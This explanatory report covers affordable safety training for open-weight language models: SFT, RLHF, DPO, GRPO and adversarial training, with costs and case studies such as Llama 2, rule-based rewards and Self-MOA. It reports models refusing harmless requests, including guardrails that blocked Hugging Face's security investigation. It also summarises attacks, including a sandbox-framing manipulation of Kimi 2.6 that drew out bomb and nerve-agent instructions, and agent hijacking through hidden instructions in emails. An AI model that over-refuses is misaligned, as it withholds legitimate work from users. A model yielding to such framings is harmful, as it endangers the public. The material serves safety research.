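# Affordable safety training for open-weight language models: combining supervised fine-tuning, RLHF and adversarial training

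## The three kinds of training and what they cost

Developers use safety training to make a language model refuse harmful requests while still helping with everything else. It comes after pretraining, the long and expensive stage in which the model learns to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) across a huge body of text. Pretraining produces a base model, which continues text fluently and seldom refuses anything. Developers turn the base model into an assistant with further training on a much smaller scale, and most of the methods they use for safety are the same ones that make the assistant useful.

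The largest laboratories can pay annotators to write and compare answers, and specialists to attack the model before release, but many teams have neither. A typical small team has a downloaded base model of seven or eight billion parameters, a few GPUs and no annotators. The team can train the model on examples of good answers, or compare or score the model's own answers and train it towards the better ones. It can also search for attacks that break the model and train on those. There is no agreed mix of these methods, and they require quite different resources.

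### What a developer releases

The UK government's AI Security Institute defines an open-weight model as one "whose parameters anyone can download, run, and modify" (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*). A fully open model also comes with its training data, code and intermediate checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). Olmo 3, from the Allen Institute for AI, and the Swiss model Apertus are fully open, but such models are rare. Mozilla, the non-profit behind Firefox, counted 16 notable open releases in September 2026, and none supplied the data recipe that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind frontier US*.

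A safety team working with a fully open model can look up which refusals the developer trained in, and can start again from an earlier checkpoint if it dislikes them, whereas a team that has only the weights must build on training it cannot inspect.

The strongest open-weight models are also too large for a team with a few GPUs, which will have to train a much smaller one. *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026) lists four Chinese models, GLM 5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8, among the most capable. Newer models keep arriving, and *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the proprietary frontier in early December. But the weights of Kimi K3 take up about 1.56 terabytes, and Mozilla's configuration for just running the model lists 64 or more accelerators. Tom's Hardware noted that the best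 open model that fits on one GPU scored 23 points below the leader on the capability index Mozilla used.

The safety training of those large open-weight models is patchy, even though their developers are well funded. SaferAI, a safety non-profit, tested GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June 2026, on offensive-cyber and dual-use biology tasks. The model refused none of them, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*, which drew on TechCrunch's account. Anthropic's closed model Claude Opus 4.7 refused so consistently that SaferAI could not finish the cyber benchmark on it.

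A second evaluation, by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), had mixed results. CAISI downloaded the same weights and ran them on its own servers. Its *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) reports that the model refused most of 30 cyber requests with a clearly stated malicious purpose, even when testers used a public jailbreak (a prompt people share to get round refusals). The model refused none of the ten tasks that required it to work step by step towards an exploit for a flaw in Chrome's JavaScript engine. It answered sensitive biology questions less often than other Chinese models but much more often than the American ones.

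The two results are probably consistent, because SaferAI's tasks and the exploit tasks involved dangerous work with no stated bad purpose, whereas CAISI's 30 requests included one. GLM-5.2's refusals seem to depend heavily on how openly malicious a request sounds, and the reason may be that its safety data consisted mainly of openly malicious requests. This explanation is a guess, but it is useful for choosing a training method because it concerns which inputs the training covered.

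CAISI tested the closed American models with their system-level safeguards switched on, such as separate classifiers that screen for dangerous content, whereas GLM-5.2 had only the safeguards trained into its weights. Part of the gap in results therefore comes from the extra safeguards, and fine-tuning would not close that part.

GLM-5.2 is not an outlier. *GLM-5.3 and the Spread of Advanced Cyber Capabilities* (Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues, 2026), a post from Z.ai's competitor Anthropic, reports that simple techniques got past the safeguards of GLM-5.2's successor between 64 and 100 per cent of the time in simulated tests. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan began tracking how models behave as autonomous agents. *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* (Whitehead, 2026) reports that open-weight models were generally easier to manipulate, though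 some closed models also did badly. All of these tests used the weights as released, but users can also change the weights to remove refusals, so the figures are a lower bound on how easy misuse is.

### Learning from target answers

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains a model to reproduce example answers token by token. Each example consists of a prompt $x$ and a target answer $y$, made up of the tokens $y_1, \dots, y_T$. Training lowers the loss

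$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the model's parameters and $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model assigns to the next token of the target, given the prompt and the target so far. A token with probability 0.5 adds 0.69 to the loss. A token with probability 0.01 adds 4.6, so the correction is strongest where the target is least like what the model would have written.

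In supervised fine-tuning for safety, the targets are refusals, ideally with an explanation or a harmless alternative, mixed with ordinary helpful answers. The training signal is detailed because every token of the target provides a correction. But the data contain only good answers, so the loss does not treat a dangerous answer as worse than a clumsy one. The model also learns from text that someone else wrote, on prompts that the team thought of.

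### Learning from rankings and scores

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) replaces the target answer with a judgement. Annotators read two answers to the same prompt and mark the better one. The developer trains a second network, the reward model $r$, to give the preferred answer $y_w$ a higher score than the rejected answer $y_l$. The usual loss for it is $-\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l)\big)$, in which $\sigma(z) = 1/(1+e^{-z})$ turns a difference in scores into a probability. The language model then writes answers of its own, the reward model scores them, and a reinforcement learning algorithm (commonly PPO, proximal policy optimisation) adjusts the language model so as to raise

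$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\, \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}}\big).$$

The second term penalizes the model for drifting from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, a frozen copy from before this stage. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over the current model's answers. It is zero when the two models agree and grows as they diverge, and $\beta$ sets the weight of the penalty. The penalty matters because the reward model only approximates what annotators would say, and a model trained to maximize its score without the penalty ends up producing strange, badly written text that still scores well.

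A developer can also put a language model in the annotators' place. This is AI feedback, and it leaves the mathematics unchanged.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) gets rid of the reward model. It starts from a fact about the RLHF objective: for any reward $r$, the model that maximises the objective is

$$\pi^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\, \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\, e^{\,r(x,y)/\beta},$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving for the reward gives $r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$. The awkward term $Z(x)$ depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when one subtracts the reward of one answer from that of another. Putting this difference into the reward model's loss yields a loss on the language model itself:

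$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}}(\theta) = -\log \sigma\!\left(\beta\left[\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_w \mid x)} - \log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_l \mid x)}\right]\right).$$

Suppose a user asks how to read a partner's messages in secret. The preferred answer $y_w$ declines and suggests a conversation, while the rejected answer $y_l$ gives instructions. Under the reference model, the refusal has a log-probability of −24 and the instructions −20, so the instructions are about 55 times as likely ($e^4$). At the start, the trained model equals the reference, so both log-ratios are zero and the loss is $-\log \sigma(0) = 0.693$. After some training steps, the refusal has risen to −20 and the instructions have fallen to −26, which makes the refusal about 400 times as likely ($e^6$). The log-ratios are now +4 and −6, a difference of 10. With $\beta = 0.1$,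 the loss is $-\log \sigma(0.1 \times 10) = 0.313$.

The DPO loss can also fall while the model becomes less likely to produce the refusal than it was before training. If the log-probability of the refusal falls to −28 and that of the instructions falls further, to −38, the log-ratios are −4 and −18. Their difference is 14, and the loss drops to 0.220, lower than before. The lost probability has gone to answers outside the pair, which may be safe or unsafe. The loss depends only on the difference between the two log-ratios, so it doesn't control which answers gain that probability. This is one reason developers often run SFT on good answers first.

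Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO) goes back to sampling. For each prompt the model writes a group of $G$ answers, a scorer gives each a reward $r_i$, and the algorithm compares each reward with the group's average:

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \operatorname{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\operatorname{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}.$$

This number is the advantage. Training makes the tokens of an answer more likely if its advantage is positive and less likely if it is negative. In full, the algorithm raises

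$$\frac{1}{G}\sum_{i=1}^{G}\frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t}\min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\; \operatorname{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\epsilon,\,1+\epsilon)\,A_i\big) \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_\theta\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\big),$$

where $\rho_{i,t}$ is the token's probability under the current model divided by its probability when the model wrote the answer. The clipping removes the incentive to move that ratio far from 1 in a single update. PPO needs an additional network to estimate how good an answer ought to be; GRPO uses the group's average instead.

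Suppose a model gives eight answers to a harmful request, and two refuse (reward 1) while six comply (reward 0). The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is 0.433, so each refusal has an advantage of +1.73 and each compliant answer has one of −0.58. If all eight refuse, every reward equals the mean and the advantages are zero, so the compute used to generate the answers produces no training signal. The same happens when all eight comply, as is usual for a base model.

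When a program can check the answer, as in mathematics, developers can use the result of the check as the reward. This is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). No such program exists for safety, so a person or a model has to read the answer and decide whether it is harmful.

### Choosing harder inputs

SFT, RLHF, DPO and GRPO all take the prompts as given. Adversarial training is a way of choosing them. The standard statement is a problem with two nested parts:

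$$\min_{\theta}\; \mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\left[\,\max_{\delta \in \Delta}\; \mathcal{L}\big(\theta;\, x + \delta,\, y\big)\right].$$

Adversarial training alternates between two steps. For each request $x$, an inner search looks for the change $\delta$, within a permitted set $\Delta$, that maximizes the model's loss. An outer step then adjusts the parameters so that the model behaves well on the altered request. The search has to be repeated because an attack may stop working once the parameters are updated. The method matured in image recognition, where $\delta$ is a faint pattern of pixels. For a language model, $\delta$ can be a string of odd tokens at the end of a prompt, a rewording, an invented scenario, or a small shift in the numbers the network uses to represent the words.

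A recent attack on Kimi 2.6 illustrates what the inner search looks for. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security company Mindgard interfered with the model's system instructions and convinced it that it was running in a sandbox, an isolated test environment, after which it produced instructions for bombs and nerve agents. Only the framing of the dangerous requests was new. The attack took a week, and a training run needs thousands of such framings, so the inner search has to be automatic and cheap.

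The formula leaves the choice of loss $\mathcal{L}$ open. It can be the SFT loss with a refusal as the target $y$, the DPO loss with a refusal and a harmful answer as a pair, or the negative of a scorer's reward, which makes the outer step reinforcement learning. A team can therefore combine adversarial training with any of these methods, because choosing a loss and deciding whether to search for hard inputs are separate decisions. This is often hard to see in the literature. The large survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (Yang, Han and colleagues, 2026), for instance, covers SFT and RLHF in its chapter on alignment and adversarial training five chapters later, in its chapter on distribution shift.

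There is reason to expect the combination to help. Under GRPO, the model learns nothing from a harmful request it always refuses, but an attack that works half the time makes that request useful for training again. Experiments are needed to tell whether the benefit justifies searching for attacks.

Many teams add a fixed list of known jailbreaks to their SFT data. This is sensible, but it falls outside the definition of adversarial training because the attacks don't come from a search against the model being trained, and the list does not get harder as the model improves.

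### Measuring the result

Safety is usually measured by the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests or attacks that draw an unsafe answer. Lower is safer, but ASR alone is a poor guide because it doesn't measure whether a model is still useful. A program that answers every prompt with "I can't help with that" has an ASR of 0 per cent, but it also refuses every harmless request. A model that training has damaged so badly that it outputs gibberish also has an ASR of 0 per cent, and its answers may not even be counted as refusals.

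Two more measures detect these cases. Over-refusal is the refusal of harmless requests, and testers measure it with prompts that only sound dangerous, such as a question about how to kill a computer process. The safety tax is the capability a model loses through safety training. If a model solves 70 per cent of a set of mathematics problems before the training and 66 per cent after it, the tax on that test is 4 percentage points. The one-line program has an over-refusal rate of 100 per cent and loses all capability.

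Over-refusal does harm, including to safety work. When OpenAI's agents broke into the servers of Hugging Face, which hosts most open-weight models, the guardrails on Claude Opus and Fable misclassified the company's reverse engineering as an attack and blocked it. CBS News reported that Hugging Face used open-weight models to help with the investigation instead.

An ASR also depends on how hard the attacker tries. If each attempt has a 5 per cent chance of success, 30 independent attempts have a 79 per cent chance of at least one success, so reported ASRs of 5 per cent and 79 per cent can describe the same model. *A Safety Report on GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro, Qwen3-VL, Doubao 1.8* (2026) gives a real example, in which models that did well on standard safety benchmarks had worst-case safety rates below 6 per cent under attack.

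CAISI tested models against agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email, calendar entry or document that the model reads, using both published and new attacks. For each scenario type, it chose whichever of 31 public attacks worked best on one set of cases, then tested that attack on another set. GLM-5.2's attack success rate was zero, but this result covers only published attacks. CAISI then used an automated system to devise new attacks against each model. GLM-5.2 withstood more of these attempts than other open-weight models but fewer than the closed American ones.

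Answers also have to be labeled safe or unsafe, and at this scale the labeling is nearly always done by a language model, called a judge model. An answer can comply with a harmful request without being very useful for causing harm. CAISI measured both whether the model complied and how many relevant details each answer contained, and the best public jailbreak tended to lower the amount of detail in GLM-5.2's answers to cyber requests. A judge that checks only whether the model refused would miss that drop in detail.

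### The bill

The methods differ most in what they need to have ready before and during training.

| Method | What each training item needs | Networks in use during training | Answers sampled during training |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | A prompt and a good answer | The model | None |
| DPO | A prompt, a better answer and a worse one | The model and the reference | None |
| RLHF with PPO | Comparisons for the reward model, then prompts | The model, the reference, the reward model and a value network | At least one per prompt |
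| GRPO | A prompt and a scorer | The model, the reference and the scorer | A group per prompt |
| Adversarial training | Whatever its loss needs, and a search for attacks | The same, and often an attacking model | Depends on the attack |

Small teams can least afford human labels. Meta collected over a million human comparisons for Llama 2-Chat, and at that scale the original form of RLHF is too expensive for most other teams. Training examples cost less if a team can reuse public datasets, but someone still has to check that they suit the model and the languages it serves.

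GPU memory used to be the next barrier. Ordinary fine-tuning stores each parameter together with its gradient and the optimiser's running averages, about 16 bytes per parameter in a common set-up, so a model with seven billion parameters needs some 112 gigabytes before it has processed any text. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of this. It freezes each chosen weight matrix $W$ and learns a small correction to it,

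$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}\,BA,$$

in which $B$ has only $r$ columns, $A$ has only $r$ rows, and $\alpha$ is a fixed scale. For a matrix of 4,096 by 4,096, full training adjusts 16.8 million numbers; LoRA with $r = 16$ adjusts 131,072, less than 1 per cent. The frozen model takes up about 14 gigabytes at 16 bits per parameter, which fits on one good GPU. LoRA also makes DPO cheaper in a way that is easy to overlook: the reference model is simply the same network with the correction switched off, so the team need not hold a second copy.

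Sampling is slow because a model generates one token at a time. A single pass of GRPO over a thousand prompts, with eight answers of 500 tokens each, requires generating four million tokens and scoring 8,000 answers. Adversarial training adds compute to each training step. If the inner search takes ten steps and each uses as much compute as an ordinary training step, the run uses about eleven times as much compute as it would without attacks. A search over actual words can take far more than ten steps.

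The last cost is dependence on other models, which seldom appears in a paper's budget. A team without annotators usually gets its example answers from a stronger teacher model and its labels from a judge model, and both may be proprietary. The fees are often modest, but the dependence is a larger problem. The provider can withdraw or change the model, which makes the recipe hard to repeat. Its terms may restrict the use of outputs to train other models, and its guardrails may block the harmful text that a preference pair or an attack requires. The student also learns the judge's mistakes. If the judge treats every mention of a weapon as unsafe, training on its labels will produce over-refusal, and an evaluation with the same judge will count that as an improvement.

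## Llama 2-Chat: human feedback, and rules as a substitute

Meta released Llama 2-Chat with open weights in July 2023 and described its safety training in detail in *Llama 2* (2023). The models are long out of date, but the description is still useful because it covers a complete and very expensive pipeline. A smaller team has to copy, replace or do without each part.

### What Meta paid for

Meta began with SFT. Its annotators wrote prompts that they thought would lead to an unsafe answer, covering a list of risks (crime, hateful or harmful activities, unqualified advice) and styles of attack such as role play, false premises and misspelling. They then wrote a model answer that dealt with any immediate danger, explained the risk and added further information where possible. Meta collected 27,540 SFT examples in total, and stopped collecting safety examples after a few thousand. When its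 researchers compared 180 examples with the model's own outputs, the outputs were often about as good as the annotators' answers, so Meta moved its annotation budget to preference comparisons.

For each comparison, the annotator also wrote the prompt and marked how much better the chosen answer was. Meta collected 1,418,091 comparisons for helpfulness and safety. If each took two minutes, the total would be about 47,000 hours. Meta had to keep collecting them in weekly batches, because a reward model becomes less accurate as the language model's answers grow unlike those in the old comparisons. A team that downloads a public set of comparisons saves the labelling cost but still has this problem.

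Meta trained two reward models, one for helpfulness and one for safety, since good instructions for making a bomb score high on the first and low on the second. The safety model agreed with the annotators on only 64.5 per cent of pairs in Meta's safety test set, where guessing would give 50. On pairs where the annotators had marked one answer as significantly better, it agreed 94.3 per cent of the time. The reinforcement learning stage combined the safety score $R_s$ and the helpfulness score $R_h$ with a switch:

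$$R(x,y) = \begin{cases} R_s(x,y) & \text{if } x \text{ is a safety prompt or } R_s(x,y) < 0.15,\\ R_h(x,y) & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

An answer to an ordinary prompt therefore earned its helpfulness score unless the safety model rated it below 0.15. At that threshold, 89 per cent of the answers that the safety model flagged were unsafe, but it flagged only 55 per cent of the unsafe answers in the test set. These misses matter most for dangerous prompts that Meta had not tagged in advance, because an unsafe answer to one of them could earn a high reward for being helpful.

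For the first four of five versions, Meta used only rejection sampling, in which the 70-billion-parameter model wrote several answers to each prompt, the reward model picked the best, and Meta fine-tuned on that answer. It added PPO for the fifth. Meta fine-tuned the smaller models on the answers selected from the 70-billion-parameter model rather than running rejection sampling on each. A small team can similarly fine-tune its model on selected answers from a stronger one. PPO took 200 to 400 iterations of about 330 seconds each on the largest model, or 18 to 37 hours, though on hardware that few teams have. The process also had a small side effect. The third version got worse at writing rhyming poems, and Meta fixed this by adding the best answers from all earlier versions to the training data.

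Context distillation is the cheapest part of the pipeline to copy. Meta put an instruction such as "You are a safe and responsible assistant" in front of an adversarial prompt, let the model answer, and then trained it to give that answer without the instruction. On prompts the model already handled well, this made the answers vaguer, so Meta kept the new answer only where the safety reward model scored it higher than the old one.

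More than 350 people, including specialists in cybersecurity, elections and law, then attacked the models by hand over several months. Meta measured progress by counting how many successful attack prompts a red teamer found per hour, which fell from 1.8 to 0.45 for the 7-billion-parameter model. Unlike plain ASR, this measure accounts for the attacker's effort, but a team can only use it if it can pay people to attack the model.

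### How much safety data

Meta also trained six versions of the model on the same 900,000 or so helpfulness samples, adding 0, 1, 10, 25, 50 and 100 per cent of about 100,000 safety samples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst answers gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed flat.

Both scores came from Meta's own reward models, which weakens the result. It is also unclear which training method the experiment tested. Meta presents it as a change to the data in the RLHF stage, but the procedure it cites is the one for SFT, two epochs starting from the pretrained model. Although the helpfulness score stayed flat, the rate of false refusals rose with the amount of safety data when Meta counted refusals directly. With all the safety data, the rate was only about 0.05 per cent on ordinary prompts, but it was much higher on 210 harmless prompts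 written to look dangerous, such as a request for a recipe for "Christmas Crack".

Meta suspected that helpfulness held steady because the model already had so much helpfulness data. A team with 10,000 helpful examples can't assume that the same proportion of safety data would do as little harm to helpfulness.

### Replacing the annotators with written principles

Anthropic published constitutional AI, the best-known substitute for human safety labels, in 2022. In the first stage, a model answers a harmful request, criticises its answer against a written principle and revises it, and the developer fine-tunes the model on the revisions. The second stage is RLHF with AI feedback, in which a model picks which of two answers better fits a principle. People write the principles but no longer label individual answers for harm.

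Mu, Helyar and colleagues (2024) argue in *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* that the weakness of principles such as "choose the response that is less harmful" is that they leave the model to decide what counts as harmful. Mu and colleagues, who worked at OpenAI, wanted the developer to control exactly which requests the model refuses and in what tone. Their method has four steps.

1. The developer writes a policy that assigns each kind of request one of three responses: a brief refusal, a gentler refusal for people who may harm themselves, or a normal answer.
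2. The developer breaks the policy into propositions, which are yes-or-no statements about an answer. Examples are "contains a short apology", "criticises the user" and "contains disallowed content".
3. A grader, which is itself a language model, reads the prompt and the answer and judges each proposition. The method uses the probability the grader gives to "yes", so each proposition becomes a number between 0 and 1. Products of these numbers give the probability that the answer belongs to a broader class, such as "ideal" or "disallowed".
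4. A weighted sum of all these numbers is added to the score of an ordinary reward model trained on helpfulness alone.

With $r$ for the helpfulness reward model, $\phi_i$ for the grader's numbers and $w_i$ for their weights, the total reward is

$$R(x,y) = r(x,y) + \sum_{i=1}^{N} w_i\,\phi_i(x,y),$$

where $N$ is between 18 and 23 depending on the type of response. To find the weights, Mu and colleagues had a model write four answers to each prompt. For a request the model should refuse, these were one ideal refusal, two refusals with faults such as a judgemental tone, and one harmful answer. The rules determine the order of the four. For every pair in which $y_a$ ranks above $y_b$, the fitting procedure minimizes

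$$\max\big(0,\; 1 + R(x,y_b) - R(x,y_a)\big),$$

which is zero once the better answer leads by at least 1.

If the helpfulness model gives bomb-making instructions a score of 2.0 and a refusal 0.5, the loss is 1 + 2.0 − 0.5 = 2.5. We can then add two rules, with a weight of +2 on "ideal" and −4 on "disallowed content". The grader gives the refusal 0.90 and 0.02 on these, which raises its total by 1.72 to 2.22. It gives the instructions 0.01 and 0.95, which lowers their total by 3.78 to −1.78. The refusal's total is now 4.0 higher, so the loss is zero. There are so few weights that a laptop can fit them in a couple of minutes, and about 300 prompts per type of response were enough.

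The only new human labels were on 518 answers, which the researchers marked themselves to tune the grader's instructions. But the method replaces human judgement only for safety. It still needs a helpfulness reward model trained on human comparisons, a moderation model to find the roughly 6,700 safety-related prompts, and a model that will write harmful answers for fitting the weights.

### What the rules achieved

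Mu and colleagues trained three versions of a model about the size of GPT-4: one on helpfulness data only, one with extra safety labels from experienced annotators, and one with the rules. Researchers graded the answers to 353 prompts without knowing which model had produced them. The helpfulness-only model gave disallowed content in 6.4 per cent of its answers, the model with human safety labels in none, and the model with rules in 2.7 per cent. Over-refusal rates were 1.9, 15.3 and 3.0 per cent respectively. The models did about equally well on four capability tests.

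On the main score, which balances the two errors, the model trained with rules got 97.1 and the one trained with human labels got 91.7. I would give this score little weight, because the helpfulness-only model, which had no safety data, also beat the human labels with 95.8. A separate judge model, Llama Guard 2, classified answers to 790 unsafe requests taken from real conversations. It marked 14.3 per cent of the helpfulness-only model's answers as unsafe, against 1.2 per cent with human labels and 4.8 per cent with rules. The rules therefore produced a model that was nearly as safe as the one trained with human labels and much less annoying to use.

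Part of the over-refusal came from a flaw in the human data. The first model trained on it refused every harmless prompt in the evaluation. Annotators had ranked many good refusals highly on dangerous prompts, but only a third of the harmless prompts included a refusal marked as a bad answer, so the reward model learned to treat refusals as nearly always acceptable. Safety data made up only 1 per cent of the reward model's training set. Mu and colleagues repaired the data by adding refusals as bad answers to the harmless prompts, and the 15.3 per cent figure comes from the repaired version. Anyone who builds preference pairs for safety can make the same mistake, whether people or models do the labelling.

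They also removed parts of the method one at a time, using a much smaller model and automatic grading:

| Training | Answers with disallowed content (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness data only | 15.1 | 4.4 |
| Full human safety labels | 0.7 | 24.7 |
| 518 human-labelled answers | 5.1 | 28.5 |
| Rules and safety SFT | 5.5 | 6.3 |
| Rules without safety SFT | 4.2 | 11.2 |
| Safety SFT without rules | 10.8 | 4.4 |

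The column headings in the paper's appendix appear to be swapped for these rows, so the table follows the description in its text. Most standard errors are between 1 and 2 points.

Without safety SFT, the model was about as safe but refused nearly twice as many harmless requests. Without the rules, it produced about twice as much disallowed content. Most of the safety therefore came from the reinforcement learning, while SFT helped the model keep answering harmless requests, perhaps because the SFT data included good answers to borderline prompts that the model could build on. The row with 518 human-labelled answers is also relevant to small teams, because the labels helped far less in training a conventional reward model than the same number did in tuning a grader. This comparison is rough because different people labelled the two sets.

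Raising the share of safety prompts in the reinforcement learning stage made the model safer and slightly more prone to over-refusal. Raising the proportion of those prompts that call for refusal rather than an answer had a clearer effect, increasing both safety and over-refusal.

The size of the grader matters most for over-refusal. The largest grader judged 93.6 per cent of propositions correctly, and the next three sizes scored 74.8, 68.1 and 43.8 per cent. The trained models were about equally safe with all four graders, but they refused more harmless requests when the grader was small. This is because a small grader made the combined reward less reliable on harmless prompts. With the smallest grader, the reward ranked a worse answer above the ideal one in 33 per cent of comparisons on harmless prompts, compared with 5 per cent on prompts that called for a firm refusal. Recognising a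 refusal takes a much less capable grader than judging whether the refusal was right. Open-weight models have improved a lot since 2024, so a small team may now be able to run a good enough grader itself, but it should check that grader on harmless prompts in particular.

### Letting the model supply its own failures

In *Can Safety Emerge from Weak Supervision?*, Saha, Halder and colleagues (2026) go further and use no new human preference labels. Their method, Self-MOA, is also a form of adversarial training. They tested it at Samsung on four models of 1 to 2 billion parameters from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families, using LoRA and 4-bit weights on V100 GPUs with 32 gigabytes of memory.

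Each round starts with 1,000 harmful prompts from a pool. One attacking model writes variations on them, and another disguises their purpose, for instance by presenting the request as research for a novel. The target model writes several answers to each disguised prompt. Llama Guard 3 then scores the answers for safety, and UltraLM-13B scores them for helpfulness. Prompts that drew an unsafe but helpful answer become training data for the attacking models. Pairs of answers with sufficiently different scores become preference data, and the target model goes through another stage of training after every 1,000 pairs. Over 15 rounds, the four models went through five to eight stages.

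That makes 5,000 to 8,000 pairs. The comparison models were trained on about 70,000 pairs from PKU-SafeRLHF, a public preference dataset with human supervision. Saha and colleagues put the reduction at 6 to 11 times. The 5,000 to 8,000 figure excludes the 12,400 seed prompts, the 10,000 sentence pairs and 300 hand-disguised prompts used to start off the attacking models, and any human labels used to build the judges.

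The training loss is a variant of DPO for more than one goal. Writing $\Delta$ for the difference between the two log-ratios in the DPO loss and $s$ for the safety score, it is

$$-\log \sigma\Big(\beta\big[\Delta - 0.99\,\big(s(x,y_w) - s(x,y_l)\big)\big]\Big).$$

Here $y_w$ is the more helpful answer of the pair, whether or not it is the safer one. Lowering the loss always makes the more helpful answer more likely relative to the other, and the safety scores only slightly change each pair's weight. With $\beta = 0.1$ and a safety gap of 0.8, a pair starts with a weight of 0.52 if the helpful answer is the safe one and 0.48 if it is the unsafe one. The original version of the loss divides by the helpfulness weight of 0.01, which makes this difference enormous, but Saha and colleagues removed the division because it caused large, unstable updates. It therefore isn't obvious from the formula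 why the models became safer, but the helpfulness judge may often have preferred a considerate refusal to a harmful answer.

The measured gains are still substantial. On six sets of harmful prompts, the average safety score was 41.2 per cent better than before the training and 17.1 per cent better than with PKU-SafeRLHF. Helpfulness scores on the same prompts were 9.4 and 6.75 per cent lower in those two comparisons, and part of that drop is desirable because a harmful answer can score as helpful. On harmless prompts, helpfulness was 4.1 per cent lower than before training, about the same loss as with PKU-SafeRLHF. These figures are changes in a judge model's average score, so they don't measure changes in ASR or over-refusal. Scores on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, changed by a point or less, but all four models got worse at LAMBADA, a word-prediction test, by up to 5 points.

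Human raters judged Self-MOA less favourably. They scored answers to 30 prompts per model, with one rater per answer, and preferred Self-MOA on safety for two of the four models and PKU-SafeRLHF for the other two. Self-MOA's average lead of 7.9 per cent comes entirely from Gemma 2, where it scored 3.20 against 2.13. The two methods are practically level across the other three models. Matching a dataset of 70,000 pairs with about a tenth as many would still be useful, but 30 prompts are too few to show that Self-MOA does so.

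Saha and colleagues first removed each model's existing safety training, by fine-tuning it on 15,582 harmful questions and answers, to see what their method added. Most teams would start from the released model with its safety training intact, and they warn that the method may perform differently there.

### Whether feedback generalizes better

Meta argued that feedback should work better than demonstrations because a model trained on written answers learns the annotators' bad answers along with their good ones, and can't become much better than the best writer among them. People can recognise a good answer that they couldn't have written, and their comparisons teach the model to avoid the worst answers. This explains how feedback might improve quality, but a separate test is needed to show whether the resulting safety carries over to unfamiliar requests.

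In an influential 2023 comparison, Kirk and colleagues found that RLHF with PPO generalised better than SFT to inputs unlike the training data, but gave less varied answers. They tested summarising and instruction following, so the result doesn't directly concern refusals. In *Towards a Theoretical Understanding to the Generalization of RLHF*, Li, Yi and colleagues (2026) prove that RLHF's generalisation error shrinks with more data under a simplified reward model. Their bound covers only RLHF, so it can't show that RLHF generalises better than SFT.

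Janiak, Moska and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods*, extended the comparison to safety. They started with a 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model already fine-tuned to follow instructions, and trained copies of it with PPO, DPO and two relatives of DPO, KTO and ORPO. KTO learns from single answers marked good or bad instead of pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and needs no reference model. They also tested best-of-16, which requires no further training because the SFT model writes 16 answers and the reward model from the PPO run picks one. The table gives the ASR on test prompts from PKU-SafeRLHF, which also supplied the safety training data, and on two other sets of harmful prompts.

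| Method | PKU-SafeRLHF (%) | BeaverTails (%) | DataAdvisor (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 17.4 | 57.9 | 91.4 |
| Best-of-16 | 13.3 | 54.0 | 88.1 |
| ORPO | 7.4 | 39.0 | 50.1 |
| KTO | 4.5 | 31.2 | 37.1 |
| PPO | 6.1 | 18.0 | 0.4 |
| DPO | 1.9 | 12.6 | 2.6 |

These figures are for nearly deterministic sampling (temperature 0.1). Over-refusal was at most 2.2 per cent for every method, so the low ASRs don't come from refusing everything. A Llama model with 70 billion parameters judged the responses, and its safety verdicts matched human annotators' about 98 per cent of the time.

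The SFT model does badly in the table, but it was trained only on ordinary instructions, while the PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO models also learned from PKU-SafeRLHF. Janiak and colleagues acknowledge this and explain that they wanted to isolate the effect of adding safety preference data. The gap between SFT and PPO therefore reflects differences in both method and data, and the table doesn't show how much each contributes. The missing control is to fine-tune the same model on the safe answers from PKU-SafeRLHF and test it on the same prompts.

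The four methods that shared the safety data are easier to compare. They differ by less than 6 points on prompts like those in training and by almost 50 on DataAdvisor, so a test drawn from the training distribution would have missed most of the difference. ORPO, the method closest to SFT, generalized worst. Janiak and colleagues suggest that its supervised component may be the cause, which would fit the claim that SFT generalizes poorly. But the methods also used different learning rates and penalties. The test prompts were also plain harmful questions, without the disguises a determined attacker would add.

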